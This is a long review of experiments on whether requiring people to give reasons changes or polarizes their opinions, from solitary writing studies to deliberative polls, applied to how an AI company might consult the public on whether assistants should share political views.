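Sloman and Vives tested this with four policies. They expected views on canceling student debt and capping prescription medicine prices to depend on consequences, and views on background checks for gun buyers and stricter conditions for American citizenship to depend on protected values. After trying to explain any of the four policies, people felt they understood it less well, but their views became less extreme only on student debt and medicine prices. Sloman and Vives also pointed out that Crawford and Ruscio had used the same policies as the original experiments eight years later, when people might have come to support or oppose them out of party loyalty.

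The argument is plausible and would explain the results in Hong Kong, but four policies are very few. Student debt differs from gun control in many ways besides the role of protected values, and any of these could account for the result. The appeal to the eight-year gap came after the repeats had failed, and nobody had measured how entrenched opinions on those policies were at either time. Yılmaz's results also count somewhat against the argument, since explanation should have worked on the non-moral policies. But considering a policy a moral issue is not quite the same as holding a protected value about it, so the thesis does not refute the argument. Levy lists three other papers that did find moderation and thinks that, on balance, the effect often occurs.

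The rule about political opinions could belong to either category for different people. People who fear that the assistant would sway elections may become less sure when they find they can't explain how, but explaining the effects would be irrelevant to people who object on principle. How the company describes the issue may also lead people to focus on effects or on principles. In a talk titled *The Cost of Conviction*, Sloman argues that describing an issue in terms of sacred values makes people less willing to compromise and more easily outraged than describing it in terms of outcomes. Asking people "What would happen if assistants did this?" may therefore produce different ratings from asking "Why do you believe this?"

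Levy also questions whether moderation of this kind is an improvement. Few people understand how vaccines work well enough to judge a vaccination policy for themselves, but they can rely on people who do. Failing to explain the mechanism shows them only the limits of their own understanding. If they then become less confident in the policy, Levy argues, they may be giving up a well-grounded belief. This objection is weaker for AI behavior rules, where there is less settled expert knowledge and much of the disagreement is about values. But it applies to the technical parts, such as how easily a determined user could get around a rule.

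### Reasons that change a choice

These experiments all measured how strongly people supported or opposed something. Another group of psychologists, led by Timothy Wilson, studied whether giving reasons changes which option people pick. Wilson and Richard Nisbett had earlier argued that people often don't know why they prefer what they do.

In the best known of these experiments, students evaluated five posters. Two showed paintings, Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises, and the other three were humorous, including two captioned photographs of cats. Half the students wrote why they liked or disliked the posters. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject, so that both groups wrote something. Everyone then chose a poster to take home. Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) reports that the students who wrote about their degree rated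 the paintings about 7 out of 9 and the humorous posters about 4, and that 95% of them took a painting.

The students who had analyzed their reasons tended to choose humorous posters over paintings. Three weeks later, they were also less satisfied with the posters they had taken home than the other students were. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, think that people who look for reasons notice whatever is easy to put into words and sounds sensible. It is easier to say why a caption is funny than what is appealing about a painting of water lilies. The researchers think the students chose posters that matched the reasons they had come up with, and that those reasons later mattered less to them.

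Wilson and Schooler (1991) had found something similar in *Thinking too much*. They had 49 students taste strawberry jams and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. A second study, with 243 students choosing college courses, also used expert opinion as the standard. It is debatable whether disagreeing with experts about jam is a mistake, since people eat jam for their own enjoyment. The poster experiment avoids this problem by letting students judge their own choices later.

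Nisbett and Wilson's theory left open whether people adjust their preferences to fit the reasons they come up with. People in the poster experiment seem to have done so. If something similar happens with AI rules, requiring reasons would favor options whose advantages are easy to state. A person who likes an assistant that is frank about small matters and careful about large ones may struggle to explain how to tell the two apart, and may settle for "It should be neutral" because that is easier to defend.

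A company could borrow the three-week follow-up. It could let people choose between an assistant that gives its views on request and one that declines, have half of them write reasons before choosing, and ask everyone after three weeks of use how happy they are with their choice. If the people who wrote reasons were less happy, the company would have grounds to give their choices less weight. But posters and jams are matters of taste, while a rule for an assistant also affects other people. Someone might reasonably vote for a rule they find a little annoying, so low satisfaction would not necessarily mean that their reasons had misled them.

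### Expecting to justify an answer

Expecting to give reasons can be enough to change an answer. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this by telling people that they would have to justify their views on subjects such as affirmative action and defense spending to another person. In an experiment published in 1983, people who knew whether the listener was liberal or conservative gave opinions closer to the listener's. People who did not know the listener's views thought about the subject in a more complex way, acknowledging several sides and the trade-offs between them.

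In 1989, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger added a condition in which some people stated their opinions before writing down their thoughts, while others wrote first. People who expected to justify an opinion they had already stated mostly defended it, and their thinking became more rigid. Respondents who write a reason after the software has locked their rating may likewise concentrate on defending that rating and become more set in their views before the next question.

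When an AI company asks people for reasons, they may already know its views. If a survey has OpenAI's name at the top, respondents who know that the company counts a model's personal opinions as political bias might lean toward saying that assistants should not share their opinions, especially if they have to justify the answer. Respondents who dislike the company might lean the other way. A neutral survey firm that doesn't name its client would come closer to Tetlock's unknown listener, though people who later learned who had paid for the survey might feel misled.

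Expecting to justify an opinion may also weaken the influence of party loyalty on it. In 2014, the political scientists Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook published a survey experiment about an American energy law. People who learned that a party had endorsed the law tended to follow their own party's lead. This tendency disappeared when the researchers urged people to be even-handed and told them they would have to justify their judgment. Under those instructions, the gap between the two parties' supporters should shrink before anyone writes down a reason.

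The researchers gave the request for even-handedness and the warning together, so it is hard to know which of them produced the effect. A request to be even-handed costs a company nothing and doesn't deter people who dislike writing, so it would be worth testing on its own before requiring anyone to write reasons. Party loyalty may also be a smaller problem for AI rules than for energy laws, as long as many voters don't know their party's position on how a chatbot should talk.

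### Replying to arguments on paper

In the experiments described so far, people had only their own thoughts to draw on. A few researchers have also given people opposing arguments to read and respond to. This exposes them to other people's reasons, as a discussion would, but without the social pressure of meeting in person.

Maier and Bächtiger (2024), in *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos*, used this design in an experiment on whether foreigners who have lived in Germany for at least five years should be able to vote. In the fall of 2020, they randomly assigned 286 German citizens to three groups. A control group read a general text about voting rights. The other two groups read three arguments for letting foreigners vote and three against. One of these two groups then wrote a reply in what looked like an online forum, where two other participants appeared to be arguing for and against.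 The researchers had scripted both sides and kept new information out of the forum.

Participants began at an average of 41.2 on a scale from 0 (strong rejection) to 100 (strong approval). Those who wrote replies ended about 3 points lower than the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. After Maier and Bächtiger adjusted for differences between the groups, such as age and education, the gap was about 5 points and statistically significant. They found no sign that thinking about the arguments made people more inclusive, which some deliberative theorists expect it to do.

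They also estimated how the effect depended on people's starting positions. The table shows what their estimates imply for three starting positions, compared with the control group. The figures are approximate because they come from rounded coefficients.

| Starting position | Read arguments | Read arguments and wrote a reply | Difference due to writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.7 | −7.5 | −1.8 |
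| 41 (the average) | −1.6 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| 90 | +3.3 | +2.4 | −0.9 |

People who strongly opposed letting foreigners vote moved further against it, and people who strongly favored it moved slightly further in favor. Among those who began skeptical, 36.7% of the people who wrote replies became more extreme, compared with 24.1% of the control group. Only 8.4% of participants changed sides. Maier and Bächtiger call this a "clarification effect", in which people find out where they stand and become firmer in their view.

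The last column is the most relevant to a company considering a reason requirement, because it compares people who read and wrote with people who only read. The differences are less than two points on a 100-point scale and, with about 95 people in each group, are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the change also appeared among people who read the arguments without writing a reply.

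It is harder to tell whether people clarified their views or used the arguments to entrench themselves, since the ratings could mean either. Some evidence favors clarification. People who had written replies could later list about 50% more arguments than the control group, counting arguments on both sides. Their arguments also showed more integrative complexity, a measure of how far a person recognizes several perspectives and connects them, although people who had only read the arguments did just as well on this. But Maier and Bächtiger acknowledge that they can't say whether the additional arguments caused the firmer views. If people had really clarified their views, their new answers should be more stable than their old ones a month later, and should better predict how they would vote in a referendum on the subject.

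Two larger experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic help show how much the wording of the prompt matters. In March 2021, 2,132 people in Germany rated whether protecting health or protecting liberty should come first, on a scale from 1 to 10. In November and December, 2,134 people in Austria used the same scale to rate compulsory vaccination, which their government had just announced. Both experiments had five groups. One read a text about the pandemic that was unrelated to the question, and one read balanced arguments. The other three read the same arguments and then wrote a short comment. Researchers asked one of these groups to respond to a position opposed to their own, another to combine the two positions, and the third to say something about the topic.

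In Germany, the average rating was 6.7 both before and after, but 42% of people had moved by at least one point. About a quarter moved toward the other side and 17% moved further toward their own. Reading the arguments made people more likely to moderate, whether or not they wrote anything. Reading alone also made some people more extreme, as did reading followed by the open prompt, but people who had to answer an opposing position or combine the two did not show this shift toward extremes.

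In Austria, where about 70% of people began at one of the four most extreme points on the scale, 84% did not change their answer. Reading alone had no detectable effect here. Only the open prompt made people more likely to moderate, and the effect came from supporters of compulsory vaccination. The two more directed prompts made people more extreme, even the request to find common ground. People who already felt under attack may have taken that request as pressure to give in. Comments written in reply to it contained more negative words than replies to the open prompt.

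The prompts also affected the quality of the comments. In both countries, people gave fuller justifications when they answered an opposing position or wrote freely than when they tried to combine the two sides. But in Germany, about half of those who tried to combine the sides made a constructive proposal, compared with 11% of those who wrote freely and 5% of those who answered an opponent. An employee who wants help rewording a rule might therefore ask people to combine the two sides, even though this produces weaker justifications and, on a heated subject, may harden some people's views. People with better-justified comments were also less likely to change their ratings, so an unchanged rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone gave the question no thought.

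The survey in the German experiment probably made people look more consistent by showing them their first rating when they gave their second. This helps people who have forgotten their first rating, but it also encourages people to repeat it.

### Separating the effect of writing from its side effects

A company testing how a compulsory text box affects ratings of the political-opinions rule would have to decide whether to ask for a rating at the beginning. An initial rating would show how each person's answer changed and whether the people who quit at the box held different views from those who stayed. Quitting is common when a survey requires writing. Maier and Bächtiger's survey company recruited about 450 people, and only 286 ended up in the analysis. But an initial rating also commits people to a view, and Tetlock's work suggests that people who have committed themselves write to defend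 what they said.

A study can avoid this by asking only half of the people for an initial rating, much as Fernbach and colleagues did in their first experiment. Varying the position of the box within each half gives four groups.

| Group | Rating at the start | Reason box | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Before the final rating | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | After the final rating | Yes |
| 3 | No | Before the final rating | Yes |
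| 4 | No | After the final rating | Yes |

If writing reasons makes ratings more extreme in group 1 but not in group 3, compared with the groups that write afterward, the commitment is responsible. If it happens in both, the writing itself is probably responsible. Groups 2 and 4 shouldn't know the box is coming, since expecting to justify an answer can have its own effect.

Such an experiment would need more people than most that psychologists have run. Fernbach and colleagues, for example, compared a group of 47 people with a group of 65. An experiment needs about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average ratings of a fifth of a standard deviation. That difference is small but could matter to a rule with divided support. Detecting a difference half as large takes about 1,600 people per group. Polarization is harder to measure than the average. If ratings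 roughly follow a bell curve, detecting a 10% increase in their standard deviation takes about 860 people per group.

Apart from the follow-up call to the students about their posters, the experiments measured people's views within minutes after they wrote. The company should ask the same people again later, because a shift that fades by the following week would be a poor basis for a rule that might govern an assistant for a year.

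Even a large and careful experiment of this kind would test only the effect of stating reasons that nobody answers. If Mercier and Sperber are right that people rely on others to find the flaws in their arguments, many respondents who keep the same ratings after writing their reasons alone would change them after talking for a few minutes with someone who disagreed.

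## Experiments that change how groups give reasons

When a company brings people together to discuss its rules, the moderator could open by asking everyone to say whether an AI assistant should share its political views, and why, or could ask only for names and let opinions come out in conversation. Baccaro and colleagues compared openings much like these because they expected people who announce a position at the start to find that position harder to give up.

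### Three ways to open a discussion

On two evenings in March 2012, 122 university students in Geneva discussed whether foreigners who had lived legally in the canton for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. An assembly was revising the canton's constitution at the time, and 40% of the adults living legally in Geneva had no vote in cantonal or federal elections because they were foreigners. Among the students, 44% were foreigners.

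The researchers randomly divided the students among three opening rules, with four groups of about ten for each rule. In the position-first groups, the moderator asked everyone to take a position in their first speech and justify it. In the introductions-only groups, the moderator asked people to introduce themselves and not to take a position yet. The reflection-first groups spent about 40 minutes on the values, principles and facts that might bear on the decision before the moderator asked them to take a position and justify it. All the groups talked for about 75 minutes, without briefings or experts. The moderators, all young men, did little more than decide whose turn it was to speak.

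Before and after the discussion, the students answered six questions about foreigners' political rights. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 (against) to 10 (in favor). The average score before the discussion was 6.3. The researchers also coded all 1,361 speeches.

| | Position first | Introductions only | Reflection first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in opinion | 0.0 | −1.4 | +0.1 |
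| Average size of change, ignoring direction | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Change in knowledge score | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Change in opinion for each extra point in the others' prior views | 0.17 | 1.14 | 0.49 |
| Speeches that raised a relevant consideration | 91% | 81% | 81% |
| Speeches without real content | 7% | 16% | 15% |
| Stated positions that came with a justification | 85% | 76% | 92% |

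Only the introductions-only groups shifted on average, and they turned against extending foreigners' rights. In the other groups, individual students' answers changed by about a point, some up and some down. Some of that change would probably have happened without a discussion, since people rarely answer the same questions identically twice. The experiment had no group that filled in both questionnaires without a discussion in between, so we can't tell how much.

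The researchers measured knowledge with eleven factual questions, and scores rose significantly in the position-first and reflection-first groups. If the score is the share of correct answers, as its size suggests, even these groups gained an average of less than one correct answer per person.

The fourth row of the table shows how far students followed the other members of their group. For each student, the researchers took the median prior opinion of the others. In the introductions-only groups, a student's opinion shifted 1.14 points further in the favorable direction when that median was one point more favorable. Under the other two rules, the researchers could not distinguish the relationship from zero.

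### A trade-off between changing minds and arguing well

The groups whose opinions changed most also learned least and depended most on what their members had thought beforehand. Baccaro and colleagues conclude that there may be a trade-off between opinion change and the quality of a discussion. Someone who has to open with a position prepares a case for it, which gives the others facts and reasons to learn from but leaves the speaker with a position to defend. Without that requirement, people can try out ideas and drop them, but they may never start arguing. Students in the introductions-only groups were free to take a position after the introductions, but only 6% of their speeches did so, compared with 13% in the position-first groups.

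The researchers had hoped that asking people to reflect first would combine the advantages of both approaches, but the results fell between the two. They suggest this may be because a moderator's request isn't enough to make people reflect.

If the trade-off is real, a company should be wary of the common assumption among organizers that a change of opinion means a discussion worked. Ratings might shift a lot after a weekend of discussion because people argued badly and followed one another, or shift only a little because they examined their reasons and found them sound.

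A reviewer of the Geneva paper suggested, more charitably, that members of the groups that moved had open minds and might think harder later. The researchers looked for signs of this in the recommendation forms that students filled in afterward, alone or together. The introductions-only groups returned 10 forms with 10 written remarks, and the reflection-first groups returned 17 forms with 17 remarks. Baccaro and colleagues saw no evidence in this that the introductions-only groups had reflected more than the others. But the position-first groups wrote only 7 remarks on their 12 forms, which fits poorly with the claim that they deliberated well.

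### Doubts about the Geneva result

The position-first rule asked for a stance and a justification together, so their effects can't be separated. Stating a stance may have been enough to hold opinions in place, while the reasons may have improved the discussion. If so, an organizer could avoid the trade-off by asking people for considerations on both sides before anyone takes a position. The reflection-first groups did something similar and showed as much learning as the position-first groups, but their opinions didn't shift on average either.

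The experiment also had no group that was free to leave claims unsupported. In a welcome address, the researchers told all the students to justify what they said and to consider the general interest. Students who took a position mostly justified it (76%, 85% and 92% under the three rules), and the differences were not statistically significant. But few speeches took a position. If the speeches were spread evenly across the rules, the introductions-only figure rests on fewer than 30 speeches, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

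Conformity also doesn't fully explain the shift. If people move toward the middle of their group, those above the middle come down and those below it go up, so the group's average barely changes. But in the introductions-only groups, the average fell by 1.4 points. By the researchers' estimates, a student whose companions had a median of 6, which is mildly favorable, moved about 2 points against foreigners' voting. Explicit arguments against it made up only about 1% of the speeches in these groups, so the students can't have been responding to a large number of objections. Perhaps a few skeptics influenced the others, or perhaps students who had never declared support felt free to express reservations, but the coding can't settle this.

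Baccaro and colleagues find the direction of the shift troubling because most democratic theorists think long-term residents should be able to vote. But an objection to the students' conclusion doesn't show that they reasoned badly. A company asking the public about political opinions from an AI assistant has no comparable agreement among experts to judge the answers by.

There were also very few groups, and members of a group influence one another. If a tenth of the variation in how much people changed was between groups, forty students in four groups of ten would provide about as much information as 21 people who had never met. Judging by the published figures, the difference in average change between the introductions-only and position-first groups is about 2.3 times its standard error. A strict test that counts the eight groups, rather than the 82 students in them, would require about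 2.4 for significance. The difference in learning between the same groups is no larger than its standard error. Scores rose significantly under only one of the two rules, but the true gain could still be the same under both.

The students may also be unusual. As the researchers point out, university students are generally good at formulating arguments. A demand for reasons might change a discussion more among people who are less used to giving them.

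### Writing a joint statement

Experiments can also require groups to give reasons at the end of a discussion. In November 2006, 135 people from the Turku region of Finland discussed whether the country should build a sixth nuclear power plant. *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (Setälä, Grönlund and Herne, 2010) reports that half of the small groups decided by secret ballot and half wrote a common statement. Unlike a secret ballot, a common statement requires the group to put some of its reasons in writing.

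*Deliberation and Civic Virtue* (Grönlund, Setälä and Herne, 2008) describes the day in more detail. Participants read a briefing and questioned a panel of two supporters and two opponents of nuclear power. Each person then named a viewpoint they wanted their group to discuss, and the 12 groups talked for three hours. The groups that wrote statements followed a set procedure for finding viewpoints and facts that everyone could accept as relevant, but they didn't have to agree on whether to build the plant. The researchers expected this procedure to encourage people to justify their views to one another more thoroughly, but worried that it might also increase group pressure.

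Opinions changed similarly in both sets of groups, and Setälä and colleagues found no systematic difference in social pressure. Knowledge rose more in the groups that wrote statements, most clearly on energy questions that the briefing did not answer. Since everyone had heard the same panel, members of those groups probably learned more from one another.

In Geneva, more learning seemed to go with less opinion change, but the Finnish groups that learned more did not change their opinions any less. One possible reason is that the Finnish statement came after three hours of talk, so it didn't commit anyone at the start, and it left people free to disagree about the decision itself. However, with six groups on each side of the comparison, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference in opinions.

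All participants in the Finnish experiment received instructions to justify their views, so the ballot groups don't show what happens when people aren't asked for reasons. The statement itself may be useful to a company, because a list of considerations that both sides accept as relevant would help an employee word a rule on political opinions. The Finnish results give no sign that writing the statement distorts people's votes.

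### Talking compared with studying alone

Group discussions are expensive, and people could instead read the same material and weigh the same arguments at home. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches with the help of US senators Mike Crapo and Thom Tillis. In 2017 the researchers asked residents of the senators' states about immigration reform and promised to send the senators a report.

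The researchers analyzed responses from 402 people. In small online groups with a moderator, 198 people discussed six policies by text. Another 102 went through the same information and trade-offs alone, in a survey that made them spend time on each page. A control group of 102 had access to the same material but could skip it. Everyone then answered 41 questions about the session, their knowledge, their emotions and their attitudes to government. The researchers converted the answers to a common scale from 0 to 100.

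Compared with the control group, discussion raised the answers by 5.8 points on average and individual study raised them by 3.3. The advantage of discussion came largely from how people felt about it. People who took part in discussion were more satisfied with the session and more enthusiastic when thinking about immigration. They also reported more change in their own minds, with a gain of 9 points against 5 for people who studied alone. Individual study raised scores on the factual quiz slightly more, by 7 points against 4, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

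The figure for changed minds measures people's impressions of themselves. It combines questions about changing positions with questions about learning, feeling less confused and respecting the other side, so people could score highly and still give the same answer on border security as before. The discussions also lasted 45 minutes to an hour, while the surveys took 10 to 20 minutes, so some of the benefit may come from spending longer on the subject. People also had to turn up for a discussion at a set time, which made the groups less comparable. Minozzi and colleagues corrected for differences they had measured, such as party and education, but this can't remove unmeasured differences, such as enthusiasm for talking to strangers.

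Both the discussion and the private study encouraged people to weigh reasons. A company can therefore learn from the comparison what discussion with other people adds, but little about whether to require reasons.

Tabero, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Mechanisms of Deliberation and Opinion Change*, set out a design that would separate these ingredients better. It adds live discussion to the German experiment by Maier and Bächtiger on foreigners' voting rights. With British participants, the new design has six conditions:

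| | No discussion task | Replying to arguments alone | Live text discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Control | Reflection only | Discussion only |
| Information | Information only | Information and reflection | Information and discussion |

Comparing the two cells of the first column shows the effect of information, and comparing the second and third columns shows the effect of having real people answer. The 2025 conference abstract describes the design but reports no results. The results will not show what happens when people talk without having to justify themselves, because the six conditions do not vary whether justification is required.

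### Writing reasons before a discussion

Another option is to have people write before they talk. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three, far more groups than in the Geneva or Finland experiments. Participants read a neutral introduction to one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. They rated their support on a 7-point scale, spent seven minutes on a task, and then joined an anonymous text discussion.

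One set of participants watched an irrelevant video. A second wrote a short statement of their view, prompted by questions about what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. A third answered similar questions in conversation with an AI chatbot, which the researchers instructed to stay neutral and help people examine their thinking.

| | Video | Writing alone | AI chatbot |
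|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 17% | 23% | 30% |
| Switched sides, or moved into or out of neutral, before the discussion | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Average size of change from start to finish | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

About one person in six gave a different rating after watching an irrelevant seven-minute video, so a good part of the change in any before-and-after survey is noise.

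Writing alone left people with slightly more extreme views than watching the video did, as several theories of solitary reasoning predict. The difference was about a seventh of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant, and it was one of many exploratory comparisons. Writing also made people feel they understood the policy less well. But by the end, the amount and direction of opinion change were nearly the same in all three conditions. For people who had watched the video, more of that change happened during the discussion.

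The participants who wrote down their positions before meeting anyone changed their views as much as those who wrote nothing, which is some evidence against the fear that committing to a view makes people less likely to change it. However, they wrote in private and the discussion was anonymous, so changing their minds risked little embarrassment. The Geneva students stated their positions aloud to people who could see them. Everyone in the American experiment had also recorded a rating at the start, so the comparison can't show whether that rating had already committed them to a view.

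Li and colleagues were mainly interested in the quality of the discussions, so they had a language model score each message for features such as justification, respect for counterarguments and attempts at consensus. Writing alone made no detectable difference, but the groups prepared by the chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than either of the others. The gain was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. Being asked follow-up questions may therefore matter more than having to produce a statement, though the chatbot's users also practiced typing their views to a conversation partner.

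In all three conditions, the group members who were furthest apart moved closer together as they talked. The gap between them narrowed by 0.37 points after the video, 0.45 after writing and 0.56 after the chatbot. These figures show that discussion can bring people closer, but they are weaker evidence that preparation helps, because the reported tests cover each condition separately.

### Which arguments people follow

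None of this shows whether people respond to the reasons they hear or just to how many others agree with them. In *Using Arguments to Persuade*, Hüning, Mechtenberg and Wang (2022) studied this question through California's Proposition 10, a 2018 ballot measure that would have let local governments expand rent control. They asked people how they intended to vote, placed some of them in online chats of up to five people, and asked after the election how they had voted. The 264 chats lasted about 11 minutes on average.

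Taking part in a chat had no detectable effect on whether people changed their minds. Among people with usable answers in both surveys, about 14% voted against their earlier intention, and another 12% had been unsure and picked a side. The control group was imperfect because most of its members were people the researchers had invited to chat but could not place in a full group. The survey also collected written arguments from people who didn't chat, so many of them had thought about reasons too.

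The content of the chats seemed to matter. The researchers trained a program to identify messages that gave a reason for a claim, which it did with 91% accuracy. Of the people whose chat partners offered at least one argument against their position, 17.8% changed their vote, compared with 8.9% of everyone else. Having partners who merely held the opposite view made no difference. People were less likely to change their vote if a partner agreed with them, even if that partner gave no arguments. Of those with at least one like-minded partner, 13% changed their vote, compared with 20% of those with none. Hüning and colleagues call this a double standard, in which people accept bare agreement as support but want reasons from an opponent.

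A requirement to give reasons might therefore help people who are trying to change minds but do little for those who only want to confirm what they think. But the researchers randomly assigned people to groups and did not assign anyone to use arguments. Opponents of rent control argued more than supporters did, and they also had higher incomes and more confidence in their own understanding of the issue. Listeners may have responded to that confidence. Arguments appeared to move votes only from yes to no, but the estimate for votes moving from no to yes is so imprecise that the effect could have been equally large.

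*Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports a similar link at a deliberation event with 617 people in 116 groups, where researchers matched 6,232 statements to the participants' surveys. The support that people expressed in a group predicted how its opinions later shifted, and the link was stronger when they justified their statements well. Novel arguments did not strengthen it. This is again a correlation, because the researchers did not assign some groups to argue well. They also found that opinions consistently converged in control groups, while in groups that deliberated, opinions converged on some issues and diverged on others.

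### Prompts on the screen

Online forms can ask for reasons directly. Menon, Zhang and Perrault (2020), in *Nudge for Deliberativeness*, had 80 people in Singapore, nearly all students, reply to a post that blamed immigration for strained public services. Some saw a single text box, while others saw separate boxes for their position, an explanation and supporting evidence. The researchers also varied whether the form showed a word-count bar and whether it first asked if the post's author should be able to reply.

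People with three boxes wrote 143 words on average, compared with 106 for people with one. When the researchers later asked for arguments on both sides of immigration policy, people who had used three boxes listed 6.4 and the others about 5.2. Nearly all of that difference came from forms that also had the word counter. People with three boxes and a counter listed 7.8 arguments, while those with three boxes and no counter listed 5.1, hardly more than the 4.9 from people with a plain box.

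The question about a reply had the opposite effect on length. Everyone who saw it agreed to receive a reply, but they wrote 106 words on average, compared with 143 for people who did not see it. Menon and colleagues suggest that the question made people worry about being judged. A company that wants fuller reasons may get less from respondents if it tells them that someone will reply.

The single box included the instruction "Explain your position and give supporting evidence", so everyone was asked for reasons and only the layout differed. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. Ten people used each of the eight versions of the form, so the estimates for particular combinations are rough.

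### Isolating the requirement

None of these experiments isolates the effect of requiring reasons in a group. The American experiment with written statements comes closest, because it randomly assigned people to write about their views or watch a video. But those who wrote were also asked to examine their assumptions and imagine an opponent, and once the discussion began, everyone could give reasons or leave them out.

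A company could separate the two parts of the Geneva rule with four kinds of discussion:

| | Reasons optional | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone states a rating at the start | "I'd give it a 2" is enough | "I'd give it a 2, because..." |
| Introductions only | People may state views without support | Anyone who states a view must support it |

In the right-hand column, the moderator would ask "Why?" whenever someone left out a reason. In the left-hand column, the moderator would never ask, and the welcome address would not mention justification. An automated moderator could apply the rule more evenly than human moderators, who might make mistakes. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues have already assigned 671 Finns to discussions with automated or human moderators in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, though they did not vary the demand for reasons.

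People tend to give reasons in conversation anyway. If a requirement raised the share of positions supported by reasons from 76% to 92%, which is the range in Geneva, the experiment would be a weak test of whether reasons change minds. It would still be a fair test of whether requiring reasons changes minds, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether to require them.

The experiment would be large but feasible. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 400 people per side, or 560 if they are in groups of five and a tenth of the variation again lies between groups. Each column of the table would therefore need 560 people, for a total of 1,120 in 224 groups, slightly fewer people than Li and colleagues recruited. Testing whether reasons matter more after people have declared a rating would take about four times as many people, because it means comparing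 one difference with another.

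## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on public policy

Most of the group experiments lasted no more than a day, and many relied on students or had strangers type to each other. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are closer to what a government or company might commission. Organizers recruit people to represent a whole country, give them days to learn about an issue, and often pass the results to someone with the power to act. But participants read, listen, talk and make friends over the same few days, so it is hard to tell how much the reasons mattered.

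### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered American voters met in Dallas for a long weekend. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, had recruited them from its national panel, along with a control group of 844 who stayed home. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the event and its results.

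Everyone first rated 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). The voters who went to Dallas received a briefing, checked by experts with opposing views, that set out the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. During the weekend, they alternated between small groups of about 13 people and sessions in which a panel of experts who disagreed with one another answered the groups' questions. Each session lasted 90 minutes. Before leaving on Sunday, they rated the proposals again in a confidential questionnaire. The control group also rated them again at about that time, without any briefing or discussion.

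During the weekend, moderators went through the arguments in the briefing and asked for more, but participants did not have to reveal their ratings or give reasons for them, and the groups took no votes. The ratings of someone who stayed silent all weekend counted as much as anyone else's. Fishkin and colleagues still think justification played a part. They cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who concluded that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments, and they designed the small groups to create that expectation.

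The researchers were most interested in 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other, and most members of each party leaned toward their party's end. By the researchers' count, the parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26. Across all 26, the average gap fell from 3.9 points to 3.0. The table shows five of these proposals.

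| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
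| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

A narrower gap did not always mean more moderate views. On the minimum wage, Republicans moved further from the midpoint, but Democrats moved almost three times as far in the same direction. Democrats also became more extreme on refugees and the trade agreement. On the Green New Deal, the gap widened.

The parties moved closer mostly on the divided proposals. Of the other 21, they moved significantly closer on only five. Fishkin and colleagues had predicted the largest effect on the most divisive issues, because partisans may have formed their views on them without seriously considering the other side's arguments. Large gaps can also shrink more easily than small ones.

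People who started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Some of this would have happened anyway, because a person at 10 can only move down, so a careless second answer looks like moderation. But the change was significant on every proposal when the researchers compared it with the control group's.

The two parties also came to like each other more. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly moved. Hearing good arguments from the other side may have led people to respect it, or a few days of shared meals may have made them friendlier and so readier to agree. The results don't show which explanation is right, because everyone who attended got both the arguments and the meals.

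### Ten months later

The researchers surveyed the participants and the control group again in July 2020. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the 26 divided proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but ten months later it was back up to 4.01. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell to 4.34. Compared with the control group, the policy shifts appeared to have disappeared, and much of the warmth between the parties had also faded.

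Fishkin and colleagues reply that a public consultation needs people's judgment while the issues are fresh, and that memories fade afterward. This is reasonable if a government wants advice on a single decision, but less satisfactory for a rule that people will live with for years, since the participants may no longer support what they recommended. The result also counts against the idea that considered opinions are more stable than first impressions, although an unusually bitter election campaign would have put any opinion under pressure.

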